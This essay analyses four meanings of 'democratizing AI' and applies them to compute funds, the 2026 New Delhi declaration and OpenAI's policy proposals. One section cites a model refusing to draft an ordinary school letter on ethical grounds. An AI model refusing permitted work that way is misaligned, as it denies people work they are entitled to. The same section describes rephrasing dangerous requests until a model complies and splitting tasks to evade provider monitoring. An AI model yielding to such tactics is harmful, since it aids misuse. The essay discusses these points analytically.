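# What "democratizing AI" can mean, and what each meaning implies for risk

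## What people mean by democratizing AI, and where compute comes in

Companies, researchers and governments use "democratizing AI" to mean spreading artificial intelligence, or the money and decisions that go with it, beyond the few organisations that build the most capable systems. The phrase has no settled definition, and people have used it for cheap software, downloadable models, grants of computing power, taxes on AI firms and citizens' assemblies. These give people very different things and pose very different risks.

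A minister who says that a public fund for computing power will "democratize AI" could be understood to promise four different things, and the fund could deliver one without helping with the other three. For an example of such a fund, Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, reported in November that Canada had raised its AI Compute Access Fund to C$1 billion and would pay more to firms that use Canadian-owned and Canadian-run computing. The minister might mean that more people will have AI tools, or that firms and universities without their own data centres will be able to build models. A trade unionist could hear a promise that the income from AI will reach more people, and a civil-liberties campaigner could hear that the public will get a say in what AI systems do.

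### The four meanings

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the ways in which AI companies used the term and arrived at four meanings.

Widening use means making it easier for a wide range of people to use AI. For example, someone who struggles with the official language could ask a chatbot to draft a formal complaint to a landlord. Lower prices and simpler interfaces help widen use, and better internet connections also help in some regions.

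Widening development means helping a wider range of people take part in designing and building AI systems. For example, a shopkeeper who cannot program might use a "no-code" tool to make a model that sorts customers' emails. On a larger scale, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government provided money for it.

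Sharing profits means broadly and fairly distributing the value that goes to the organisations that build and control advanced AI. One example is paying an illustrator when a developer trains an image generator on a licensed collection that includes the illustrator's drawings. Taxing AI firms to fund a basic income would do the same on a larger scale.

Sharing governance means giving more people influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be built, used and distributed. For example, a randomly chosen group of residents might hear from experts and then decide whether their city may use face recognition.

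Widening use, widening development and sharing profits all concern access, whether to tools, the means of making them, or money. Sharing governance concerns who decides, and the people who decide may well choose less access. Seger points out in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?* that democracies impose speed limits and control medicines. An electorate could just as properly vote to restrict some AI system to a few people or organizations. That is partly why Seger and colleagues prioritize governance over the other meanings.

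The meanings of democratizing AI overlap, and compute, the processing power behind AI, can fall under more than one of them. Seger and colleagues treat access to compute as a way of widening development. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, uses a very similar scheme with "benefits" in place of "profits", but lists shared compute under benefits, as part of a commons that public and private money would fund jointly. Siddarth also observes that most public discussion focuses on use and development, and doubts that either will get far without investment in benefits and governance.

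### A short history of the phrase

Microsoft promoted the phrase early, in a 2016 campaign to take AI "from the ivory towers" and make it accessible to all. Microsoft's *Democratizing AI* set out a four-part plan: AI agents, intelligence in every application, the same capabilities for every outside developer, and an "AI supercomputer" that anyone could reach through the cloud. So the promise included compute from the beginning, but as a service on machines the company would still own.

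In May 2022, Meta used the word more narrowly, to mean letting more experts study a model, at Meta's discretion. At the time, outsiders could mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only through paid services, and researchers could not look inside them. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), together with the code to train and run it and a logbook of the training. The licence ruled out commercial use, and researchers had to apply for access. By late July, Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, roughly one in seven of the more than 4,500 individuals and institutions that had asked for it, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022).

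Stability AI went further that August, when it and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download and modify under its terms of use. The company's motto was "AI by the people, for the people", and it now counts more than 350 million downloads of its Stable Diffusion models. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, defended the release as an alternative to having an unelected, centralised entity control the technology. Seger finds this ironic, because one company decided alone that everybody should have a system that can make art and also damaging fake pictures of real people. The release did a great deal to democratize the use and development of AI, but it is doubtful whether it did anything to democratize governance.

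In 2023 some companies began to use the language of democracy more literally. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in which a broadly representative group would deliberate and decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI did not bind itself to the results. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how about 1,000 US adults helped write principles for training a model.

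The older sense is still in use, and "democratization" now covers both. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists "democratization" as the first of OpenAI's five principles, with two commitments under it: AI for everyone, and key decisions made through democratic processes instead of by AI labs alone. Compute appears under a later principle, prosperity. Governments also use the word. The New Delhi summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) includes "democratizing AI resources" among its themes.

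### What researchers turn out to mean

*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether researchers define the term. The team searched four major venues for research on machine learning and language processing, covering everything up to 24 November 2023, and extracted every sentence containing "democra", apart from mentions of "democrats", which gave 4,203 excerpts. They removed irrelevant ones, such as names of organisations and sample tweets, first with a word list and then by hand. This left 916 excerpts from 506 papers that used the word as part of their own argument.

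Two of the researchers coded the first 300 excerpts independently, settled their differences and then coded the rest. Democratization was by far the most common theme, with 213 papers. The next most common, things that democracy needs or benefits from, had 67. Authors who wrote about democratization connected it with access, ease of use and lower costs, while those who wrote about democracy in other contexts connected it with debate, deliberation and decision-making.

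One researcher then went through the democratization papers to find what each aimed to democratize, how, and to what end. Of these papers, 59% didn't explain how the democratization would come about, and 75% named no goal. Where a paper did explain how, it was often through a cut in the compute, time or money that a technique requires. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that "democratization" mostly means access, and recommend that people who mean access write "access".

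Those two percentages rest on one person's reading of short excerpts, with no second coder to compare against. The team also read 30 of the papers in full and found none that specified what was being democratized or set out a plan for doing it, so the figures probably don't come from reading sentences out of context. The material is narrow, since it covers only research papers from four venues and stops in November 2023. It can't show what a minister means by the word in 2026, though this would worry me more if it were the only evidence.

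Some later papers are more careful about what they mean. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can refute a claim of "democratization" until the claimant says what has become more available. It separates the price of an input, the skill needed to obtain it, the number of games that studios ship and the number of studios. The price of one planning document fell about ten-thousandfold. The evidence on skill was partial, the rise in the number of games had other possible causes, and the study did not measure the number of studios. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) is explicitly about governance alone, and treats control over AI as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

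### Compute and access to models

Specialised chips in data centres supply most of the compute that AI systems run on. The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP.

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. An algorithm runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce those errors. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

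By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model handles. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for example, takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with that model takes 2 × 175 billion × 1,000, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about 900 million answers. One person's use is tiny by comparison, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use as much compute as the training run in days. Newer models need more compute per answer because they generate intermediate steps first.

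How people get access to a model matters as much as the size of the computation. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. They still need suitable hardware. Stable Diffusion fits on a consumer graphics card, but Meta used 16 data-centre chips to run OPT-175B. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor, limit or end its use. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes this as leasing, with the owner keeping control. Under vetted access, a provider admits only users it has checked, usually because the model could help someone do serious harm.

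| Meaning | Compute it needs | Access to a model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Widening use | Inference, in a provider's data centre or on the user's own chips | Hosted access is enough |
| Widening development | A little for fine-tuning a small model; a great deal for training a frontier model, one near the highest capability of its time | Open weights give the most freedom to adapt a model; training a new one requires no access to an old one |
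| Sharing profits | None of its own, since a tax or a donation moves money | None |
| Sharing governance | Little for the deliberation itself; some for testing a model or training it on the rules people choose | None for voters; auditors may need a good deal |

Public compute is computing capacity that a government or public body pays for and allocates to outside users. It directly affects who can use and develop AI, but profits and decision-making power are shared only if the terms require it.

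### Four hazards

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in cyber operations, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The case for wide use can be weak when the danger of misuse is large. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software. Access to it mainly benefits pharmaceutical researchers, and others could use it to find toxins. If only a few approved laboratories ran the software, everyone could still get the medicines.

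Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, even if none of them has yet used it to do harm. It is hard to undo because a developer cannot recall open weights. A cautious release does not always prevent it. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but they leaked within about a week. Google researchers withheld the code for a method of cloning image styles, but an outsider reproduced it in 11 days and published the result. Limited access to compute can still slow proliferation, because someone who has the weights or knows the method needs chips to build or modify a large model. Seger and colleagues therefore want the risks and benefits weighed before anyone distributes large amounts of compute, just as before a release of weights.

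Accidents are unintended harms that happen because developers or operators control a system poorly. They range from faulty code and bad advice to what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Wider development adds developers, some of whom will be careless or short of money for testing, but it also adds outside researchers who may find flaws that the original developer missed.

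Concentration of power means that a few companies, governments or people control AI or what it makes possible. This risk can be a safety reason to spread AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) presents wider access as a possible defence against the economic and political disempowerment of individuals and whole nations, and suggests cheap, collectively owned models as one way to achieve this. Hosted access does not give users ownership. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that OpenAI's principles focus on putting AI in the hands of end users and do not present competition among providers as the alternative to concentrated power. A company providing hosted access could serve most of the world and still decide alone what its model will do, what it costs and who loses their account.

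## How to tell which meaning a proposal intends

The word "democratize" rarely settles what a proposal means, but what the proposal would hand over usually does. Five questions help to find the meaning:

1. What does the recipient get: answers from a model, a model, chips, money or votes?
2. Who gets it: individuals, firms, researchers or states?
3. Can the giver take it back?
4. Who sets the conditions?
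5. What can the recipient do afterwards that was impossible before?

The table shows the answers that usually go with each meaning.

| | Widening use | Widening development | Sharing profits | Sharing governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | Answers from a model | A model, data or chips | Money or shares | Votes, seats or a veto |
| Usual recipients | Individuals, firms, public services | Researchers, start-ups, states | Citizens, workers, people whose work trained a model | Voters, or a panel drawn from them |
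| Can the giver take it back? | Yes, by closing the account | Yes for time on chips, no for downloaded weights | Depends on the law behind the payment | Easily if a panel only advises, less easily if a law protects it |
| Who sets the conditions | The provider | The funder, or whoever writes the licence | The legislature, or the company that pays | The participants, at least in part |
| New ability | Getting a task done | Building or changing a model | Spending or saving more | Stopping or changing a decision |

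Even when it is obvious what people will receive, it helps to ask what they will newly be able to do, because they can use the same thing for different ends. A university given time on a public cluster could train a model of a minority language, which would widen development, or run a chatbot for its students, which would widen use.

The questions about withdrawal and conditions show how much control moves to the recipient. A company can later close a free chatbot account, but it can't recall a free model that someone has already downloaded. Being able to close accounts can be an advantage, because it lets the provider cut off a user who is writing malware.

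Conditions matter a great deal when the recipient is a country. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that a country with powerful servers has not democratized power if the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing still control the models on them. Tang says the country might even be worse off than before, because the local machines let a distant authority collect data in real time. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on AI resources, heard a similar worry from governments. In a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Garg said most of them wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it.

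Many proposals hand over more than one thing, and each part has to be assessed separately. For example, a bill might pay for start-ups' computing time and create a citizens' panel to choose which start-ups get it. The funding lets more companies develop AI. The panel gives citizens a share in governance if the ministry has to follow its choices, but only over who gets computing time, not over what AI companies may build.

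It is also possible that a proposal hands over nothing at all.

### The New Delhi declaration

Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund have endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February. Its passage on "democratizing AI resources" is three sentences long, short enough to go through in full.

In the first sentence, the endorsers say that deploying AI requires robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity. This is mostly about widening use. It describes a need but does not commit anyone to meeting it.

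In the next sentence, they "recognize the importance" of cheaper and easier access to the resources that would enable all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". "Develop" points to widening development, and "adopt and deploy" to widening use. Countries would get the access and their citizens are supposed to benefit, but the sentence doesn't mention giving citizens money or a say in decisions, so it doesn't propose sharing profits or governance.

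In the last sentence, the endorsers "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call "voluntary and non-binding". In UN resolutions, "takes note of" signals neither approval nor disapproval. The Charter's stated aims are to help countries get the basic resources for AI, encourage innovation that suits local needs and make AI ecosystems sturdier, all within each country's own laws.

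So the Charter commits nobody to anything. NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a release from the Indian government's digital services division, gives the Charter's purpose as promoting wider access to computing resources, datasets and AI models, which mainly means widening development. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the Charter separately from the declaration, so endorsing the declaration didn't mean signing up to the Charter. A country that endorsed both could still contribute no chips, data or models without breaking a promise.

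Some descriptions make the Charter sound firmer than this. The episode notes for *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India, describe it as "a collective commitment" that the summit adopted in its final declaration. The terms "take note" and "non-binding" don't support that reading. When a decision depends on a summit promise, it's worth checking the verbs in the original text.

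The same working group also proposed MAITRI, a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. Garg described it as non-binding and voluntary too. MAITRI remains a plan for widening development until governments put resources into it. If they do, a researcher might get computing time that no one in their own country could provide.

The rest of the declaration is similar. It takes note of a collection of successful AI projects for others to copy, which would widen use, and a network for pooling research capabilities, which would widen development. The preamble says AI's promise is best realized "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", but the declaration proposes no tax, fund or payment to share them. The section on security mentions "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration also mentions "participation", but in "social and economic activities" rather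 than in decisions about AI.

The answers to the five questions show that the declaration is meant to widen AI development and use, but has so far done little to widen either. Endorsing the text transfers nothing. The intended recipients are mostly states, any participant could withdraw at will, and the owners of the chips and models would set the terms within national law. If the plans worked, more countries could build AI suited to their own languages and needs.

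The weak wording probably helped attract so many endorsers. In *India & the Olympics of AI*, McKey observes that the ambition was broad enough for the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and Iran all to endorse. McKey considers wider access across countries a meaningful goal, but distinguishes it from stronger democratic governance within them. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, was harsher at the summit, comparing "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics, according to Digital Watch's summary. Dhar argued that technology concentrated in a few places will not benefit everyone else unless institutions make sure it does.

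The summit could have drawn on an existing Indian model for sharing governance. India's Right to Information Act lets citizens scrutinise what the state does, and some government programmes include "social audits", in which the public helps to check how they are run. The Deccan Herald opinion piece *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access* argued for extending this kind of accountability to AI. If the declaration had promised such audits, it would have given people a role in overseeing AI as well as a share in its benefits.

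### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on 6 April 2026. Unlike the New Delhi declaration, the paper discusses money a good deal and includes some proposals about oversight, so no single meaning of "democratizing AI" covers it. The Decoder summarises the economic proposals, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* picks out those on oversight. The proposals can be sorted by meaning as follows.

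| Proposal | What would change hands | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A "Right to AI" | Access to AI, which OpenAI puts on a par with literacy or electricity | Widening use, and widening development if the right includes compute |
| A public wealth fund | Returns on investments, to citizens | Sharing profits |
| Higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings | Money, to the state | Sharing profits, if the state passes the money on |
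| Trials of a four-day week at full pay | Free time, to workers | Close to sharing profits |
| Mechanisms for public input | A hearing, to the public | Sharing governance, if the input can change a decision |
| Auditing and incident reporting | Information, to auditors or authorities | None of the four by itself, though sharing governance may depend on it |

The wealth fund is the easiest to classify as profit sharing, because its returns could go directly to citizens whatever their starting wealth, according to the paper as quoted by Futurism. The four-day week fits less well, because profit sharing concerns what the builders of advanced AI earn, while a shorter week would pass on gains made by any employer who uses it. The four meanings help sort proposals, but some worthwhile ones fall between them.

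The Right to AI is the hardest proposal to place. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of policy proposed such a right in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. It had six parts: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. That list could cover almost anything. A year later, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a grant to a Brussels think tank to develop "a practical framework" for the right and to compare forms of ownership such as employee shareholding and social wealth funds. It also announced a grant to a Brazilian mathematics institute to evaluate the right as it applies to research and to study what researchers need besides access, including compute and engineering support. So, four months after the paper came out, the Right to AI could still have turned out to mean chatbot accounts, chips or shares, and someone asked to support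 it should first ask which is meant.

If a proposal calls access a "right", it also matters who can withdraw it. If a legislature made access to AI a legal right, a provider would presumably need good grounds to cut someone off, and the user could appeal. A free account under ordinary terms of service gives the user much weaker protection, even if the proposal calls it a right.

Proposals that promise "mechanisms for public input" also need careful reading. A company or ministry can hold a hearing, read every comment and then do what it had already planned. People share in governance only to the extent that their input can change the outcome.

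None of these proposals is a commitment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine, challenge or choose among them through the democratic process. Governments would have to enact the taxes and probably set up the fund. OpenAI itself promised much less: research grants, credits for its models and a series of discussions in Washington. The grants announced in August came to $1 million across 14 projects, plus up to $1 million in credits.

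Fortune reported that many readers doubted OpenAI's motives, and Tech Policy Press describes a reason for doubt. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that called for third-party audits, incident reports and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Tech Policy Press also allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making the rules.

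A wealth fund would share profits whoever suggested it, so this history doesn't affect the sorting. But it is relevant to who would set the conditions. A company can support audits in general and still oppose any law that lets outsiders decide what auditors may see.

OpenAI's August announcement separates access from governance more clearly than the New Delhi declaration does. OpenAI calls broad access "only part of the equation" and adds that technology companies should not make the remaining choices alone. This distinction makes it easier to judge the parts of the April paper separately, as readers should. A good argument for the wealth fund is not a reason to support the Right to AI, and neither proposal would give the public a say in how AI is governed.

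### "Democratic AI" as AI led by democracies

When executives and officials contrast "democratic AI" with "autocratic AI", they are usually talking about which countries will lead, a sense that fits none of the four meanings. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used the term this way in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) when he said that the world would have to choose between the two. OpenAI's *Ideas to power democratic AI* (2025) says that America is advancing democratic AI and China is advancing "its autocratic version".

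OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build AI infrastructure, prompted Lehane's remark. OpenAI (2025) defines democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and a free market with free competition. These are liberal principles, and a country could follow all of them without holding a vote about AI.

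The answers to the five questions are fairly clear for this programme. Partner countries get help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a start-up fund that combines local money with OpenAI's. In return, they invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in what OpenAI calls "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI keeps control of its models and coordinates the partnerships with the US government. The programme mainly widens use, though the start-up fund and the data centres may also widen development. OpenAI writes that it is excited to work on "future directions for global democratic input to shape AI", but the announcement contains no mechanism for such input.

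Access to democratic AI in this sense can be tightly restricted. In *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI lists promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles. The document also requires OpenAI's direct approval before any person or organisation gets access to its internal systems, intellectual property or models, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain places. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, and OpenAI sees no conflict between them and the word "democratic".

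This sense also doesn't require a public vote. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values", although Emiratis don't get to vote on the data centre.

The geopolitical sense has some substance, because if a few countries are going to control the most capable AI, it matters whether voters can remove the governments in charge. But this argument is about which countries should be ahead, and it leaves open how many people get access and whether anyone consults them. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, separates three things that people conflate here: many people having access to AI, a democratic government controlling a single dominant AI, and people voting on what such an AI should do. An elected government could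 keep its best model secret and never ask the public about it, and some people would still call that democratic AI.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The commonest error in arguments for democratizing AI goes like this:

1. Democracy is good.
2. This proposal widens access to AI, so it democratizes AI.
3. So this proposal is good.

The argument commits what logicians call equivocation, because the meaning shifts between the first step and the second. In the first step, "democracy" means a system in which people have a say in how they are governed, and most readers will agree that it's good. In the second step, "democratizes" only means that more people get something.

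The argument fails if "democratizing" has the same meaning throughout. If it means giving people a say, the second step doesn't hold, because a cheaper chatbot doesn't give anyone a say. If it means widening access, the second step is true by definition, but the first becomes "wider access to AI is good", which is what the argument was supposed to prove. That claim is doubtful for a model that can help a novice make a weapon.

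McKey found that speakers at the New Delhi summit often treated the rapid spread of AI tools as if it were the same as deepening democracy. McKey argues that authoritarian regimes can also spread AI quickly. Even in a democracy, rapid deployment can concentrate power and happen too fast for public deliberation.

Someone could repair the argument by showing how wider access would distribute power more widely. In *When is AI democratic?*, Nasi (2026) proposes that AI is democratic when it helps redistribute power instead of centralizing it. Wider access might meet that standard in some cases and fail it in others, so each proposal would need evidence.

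Dickens sketches one way access might protect people. Everyone would get an AI assistant, and then each improved version in turn. The improvements would have to be small enough that a developer who kept the newest version could not defeat everyone else's older ones combined. Dickens gives this gradual approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem of a developer who refuses to share, doubts that it would help if attacking is easier than defending, and would much rather pause AI development. Dickens nonetheless uses "democratizing AI" consistently to mean wide access, and argues that access would preserve civil liberties, not that it would amount to democracy.

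A similar error appears in the argument against AI that a data centre is undemocratic, and therefore bad, because nobody voted for it. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, objects that democracy doesn't mean putting everything to a majority vote. If a town that is 80% Catholic voted on every new building, its Muslim residents might never get a mosque. Masley argues that, likewise, a ban on chatbots would not be justified just because more people dislike them than like them. But Masley does want public control over AI that could produce powerful weapons or concentrate power. So the claim that democracy is good needs some qualification even when "democracy" has its ordinary meaning, because voting settles some questions better than others.

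A text may have slipped from one meaning to the other if its reasons concern power but its measures concern supply. For example, the introduction might invoke "the people" and warn against control by a few, while the plan measures progress in users, chips or downloads. An easy check is to replace "democratize" with "widen access to" and read the argument again. If it is no longer persuasive, it relied on the connotations of "democratize". A text that defines the word as access and keeps to that definition passes this check. The Indian government's press office, PIB, for instance, explains "democratising AI" as making the infrastructure behind AI open, affordable and widely accessible. A reader can then ask whether the benefits of doing so would outweigh the drawbacks.

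The other sign is that the proposal gives its intended recipients no court, parliament or panel through which they could reject the plan or change its terms. Its opening paragraphs refer to "the people", but its measures refer to "users", "beneficiaries" or "countries". In the New Delhi declaration, for instance, citizens are to benefit from the AI that their countries deploy, but the text gives them no way to object to it.

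## Judging proposals to widen use of AI

The goal of a proposal to widen use is for more people to get answers or finished work from an AI model. To use a hosted model, a person needs a device, electricity, an internet connection, a model that handles their language, and enough skill to ask for something useful and check the result. The provider needs enough chips to run the model for everyone who asks. Paying for one of these achieves little if another is missing, as when people are given a free subscription but have no internet connection.

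### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64, or roughly a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was above 70% in the United Arab Emirates but only 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st even though it leads in building AI.

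The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
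| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio has hardly changed, though, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. The South isn't catching up, but "falling further behind" overstates the change.

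The measure is also crude. Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for the devices people use and for internet access in each country. Anyone who used a generative AI product during the period counts as a user, so a person who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Differences in how much people use AI could be far larger than the differences in the table.

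Internet access explains a good deal of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. On those figures, about 31% of people online in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access, and newly connected people took up AI at the same rate as those already online, use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

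Income and language matter too. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. It also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text to train on, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Japan, better language support may have increased use. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a difficult knowledge test, and Microsoft reports that the share of people in Japan using AI grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. New national policies took effect there around the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the growth came from AI's improved Japanese.

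The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries have the most to gain from "small AI", meaning cheap models built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages and needs. Such models also take less compute to run.

There is less data on income groups within countries. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that rich people in affluent parts of the United States use AI more than people in disadvantaged regions. A national average doesn't show this gap, so a government that wants to reach poorer citizens would have to survey them.

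### How providers ration inference

A data centre can process only so many tokens a second. When people ask for more than that, the provider can raise prices, cap each account, make users wait or answer with a smaller model. Agents make the shortage worse, because an agent that works through a million tokens uses about a thousand times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer from the same model.

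In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026), the British writer James O'Malley describes using ChatGPT so heavily on the $20-a-month plan that it stops responding for hours or even days. The $100 plan would allow five times as much use at the same price per token, but O'Malley can't comfortably afford it.

O'Malley admits that one person's annoyance is not much of an injustice. The argument is that if AI becomes as useful as its makers hope while compute stays scarce, the intelligence people can apply to a task would be their own plus whatever they can afford to rent. O'Malley imagines agents that manage people's money or negotiate with the government over their benefits. Richer people could run more of these agents for longer, and so get more done, while the people who most need help with a benefits claim could afford the least.

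Compute might stop limiting who can get an answer of a given quality, because the price of such an answer can fall quickly. Tom Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap. Whether they would close it depends on what people use AI for. Someone who wants a letter translated needs only a good translation, even if a bank can afford a million of them. But someone fighting an eviction needs an argument that stands up to the landlord's, and if AI gets cheaper for both sides, the landlord can still buy more of it. Low prices and free allowances therefore work well for needs like translation, and less reliably when people are using AI against each other.

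Frazier proposes a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of AI tokens for every American, and gives the example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. Under the proposal, Congress would set up a fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and Maria could spend her allowance with any certified provider. The money could come from a levy on the largest AI companies or from an existing fund that subsidises broadband.

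Frazier's plan would widen use, but giving about 340 million Americans the equivalent of a $20 monthly subscription would cost some $82 billion a year at retail prices. Bulk buying and unused allowances would reduce that. Supply is a harder problem. Frazier notes that Fortune 500 companies are first in line for additional tokens, and if the number of chips is fixed for the next year or two, a subsidy might mostly push up the price of tokens. To avoid that, the government would have to reserve capacity for the programme or pay for additional capacity.

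In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggests another way to allocate compute. Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and sell extra compute through a continuous auction, which he says would direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a tenant facing eviction could be outbid by a hedge fund that needs the compute far less. Wider use would therefore depend mostly on the free version, and Zuckerberg doesn't specify how much compute it would include.

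### What a host can see, refuse and withdraw

Most proposals to widen use rely on hosted access, so the provider can usually read users' prompts and the model's answers. These records can help the provider catch criminals, but they may also contain users' medical worries and legal troubles.

Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. That would deal with much of the privacy problem but make misuse harder to detect, and elsewhere in the essay he says that AI companies should help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. A model in private mode could still refuse a dangerous request, but if someone rephrased the request fifty times until the model complied, nobody at the company would see the repeated attempts. Anyone who promises both privacy and monitoring should explain which takes priority for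 the most dangerous capabilities.

Providers also decide what their models will refuse to do. Zuckerberg gives the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If one company served most of the population, a refusal like that would be much like a rule nobody had voted on. Providers also retire old models, so a city that has replaced its advice desk with a chatbot needs to know how much notice it would get.

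Monitoring misses some misuse even when the provider can read every request, because the provider has to guess what each request is for. A request to find weaknesses in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. A careful attacker can also split a project into harmless-looking pieces, spread them over several accounts and do the worst part on an open-weight model. So monitoring probably stops careless criminals more often than skilled ones. It is still worth having, because AI helps novices most.

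### Giving some users access first

A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe for everyone can release it gradually. Seger and colleagues describe staged release, in which the developer puts out increasingly powerful versions and studies how people use each one before releasing the next. Users find uses and abuses that the developer's own testers miss, and other organisations have time between releases to strengthen vulnerable systems.

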